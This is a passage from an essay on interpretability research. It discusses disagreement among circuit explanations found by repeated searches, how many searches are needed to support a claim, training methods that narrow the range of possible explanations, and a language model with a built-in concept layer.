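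The two locations may also be compatible. A circuit's location is the part of the network where it is most concentrated, and early layers could prepare information that late layers use. Mahale argues against treating the circuits as interchangeable, because whether one circuit was right on a prompt barely predicted whether another was (kappa was below 0.05 at every size). This is weaker evidence about the largest circuits, which make few mistakes to compare. Until someone runs a test where the two accounts predict different results, the researcher could fairly report that common settings place the circuit in either early or late layers, and that the searches don't show which matters more.

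### Objections to reporting more

Reporting several explanations takes a lot of computation. Directly measuring the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts, and repeating the search takes more. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a component for measuring stability, but its validation studies don't measure how reliable interventions are across seeds.

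Even a modest number of repeated searches gives some information. If 20 independent searches all support a statement, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such searches would contradict it. With five searches the limit is 45%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 searches.

Some sets of explanations are too large to search completely. Repeated searches estimate only what a method usually finds, so they can miss rival explanations that it rarely finds. Researchers can look for rivals deliberately, as Chen and colleagues did by penalizing overlap with earlier circuits. For exact reparameterizations, researchers can often use a proof that covers every member of the set. For example, they can prove that a linear probe is equally accurate under every rotation of a residual stream without testing each rotation.

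The amount of disagreement also depends on how much detail is compared. In Mahale's study, pairs of statements disagreed 57.3% of the time when they mentioned only the location, and 76.8% of the time at the finest level of detail. Some of this increase is arithmetic, since two equally common answers produce disagreement in about half of pairs, and 12 produce it in 92%. It helps to choose the question before measuring. For example, an engineer deciding which layers to edit can ignore differences between circuits that don't affect that decision.

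No one will read 3,218 circuits. Most readers need one example, the statements that hold for every candidate, and the most important disagreement among them. Even a short report can become a formality. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. Neither group tested whether the extra information helps readers make better decisions, nor did McCormick or Mahale.

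### Reducing multiplicity through training

The alternative is to train networks so that fewer descriptions fit. Srinivas starts with gradients, which researchers use to judge how sensitive an output is to each input. The functions f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + ½sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 4.1, respectively. A model tested only on whole numbers could have either slope at those points. Training that rewards smoothness would favour f₁, and Srinivas reports that such training makes gradients less arbitrary and brings them closer to what people perceive.

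Srinivas suggests that smoothness or architectural constraints might do the same for features, but leaves open which would work. Smoothness of the overall function can't be enough, because rotating the hidden layer of the addition network changes neither the function nor its smoothness. The constraint has to depend on the internal coordinates.

One option is to penalize the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer. For the inputs 3 and 0, the penalty is 3 for the original addition network and 4.24 for the version rotated by 45 degrees. If most examples have only one nonzero input, training would therefore favour the original coordinates. But if both inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance, every rotation has the same average penalty, so a penalty of this kind can single out a basis only if the data have suitable structure.

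Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fix the names of many features before training. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a concept module between the main network and the output layer. The module writes the final hidden state as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder:

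h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + r

A token's score is the inner product of h with that token's output weights, so it splits exactly into one contribution per concept and one from the remainder. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its term in the sum. Unlike an SAE, the module is part of the computation that produces the output.

The method seems practical. The concept module accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. In training runs spanning a thousandfold range of computation, adding the module slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with two to 16 times as much computation. Several measures of interpretability improved with scale, including how accurately the model predicted the concept labels. Training directly rewards some of these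 measures, so we would expect some of their improvement from a more capable model.

Fixing the labels in advance removes most of the freedom to pick a readable description afterwards, but only for the concept layer. The network below it is still a transformer, and researchers who want to know how it computes a concept face the same choice of circuits and dictionaries as before. An exact sum also doesn't guarantee that the labels are right, because a term labelled "legal language" could carry information about something else as well. Madsen and colleagues had to choose the list of concepts, and a team with another list would train a different model and explain it differently.
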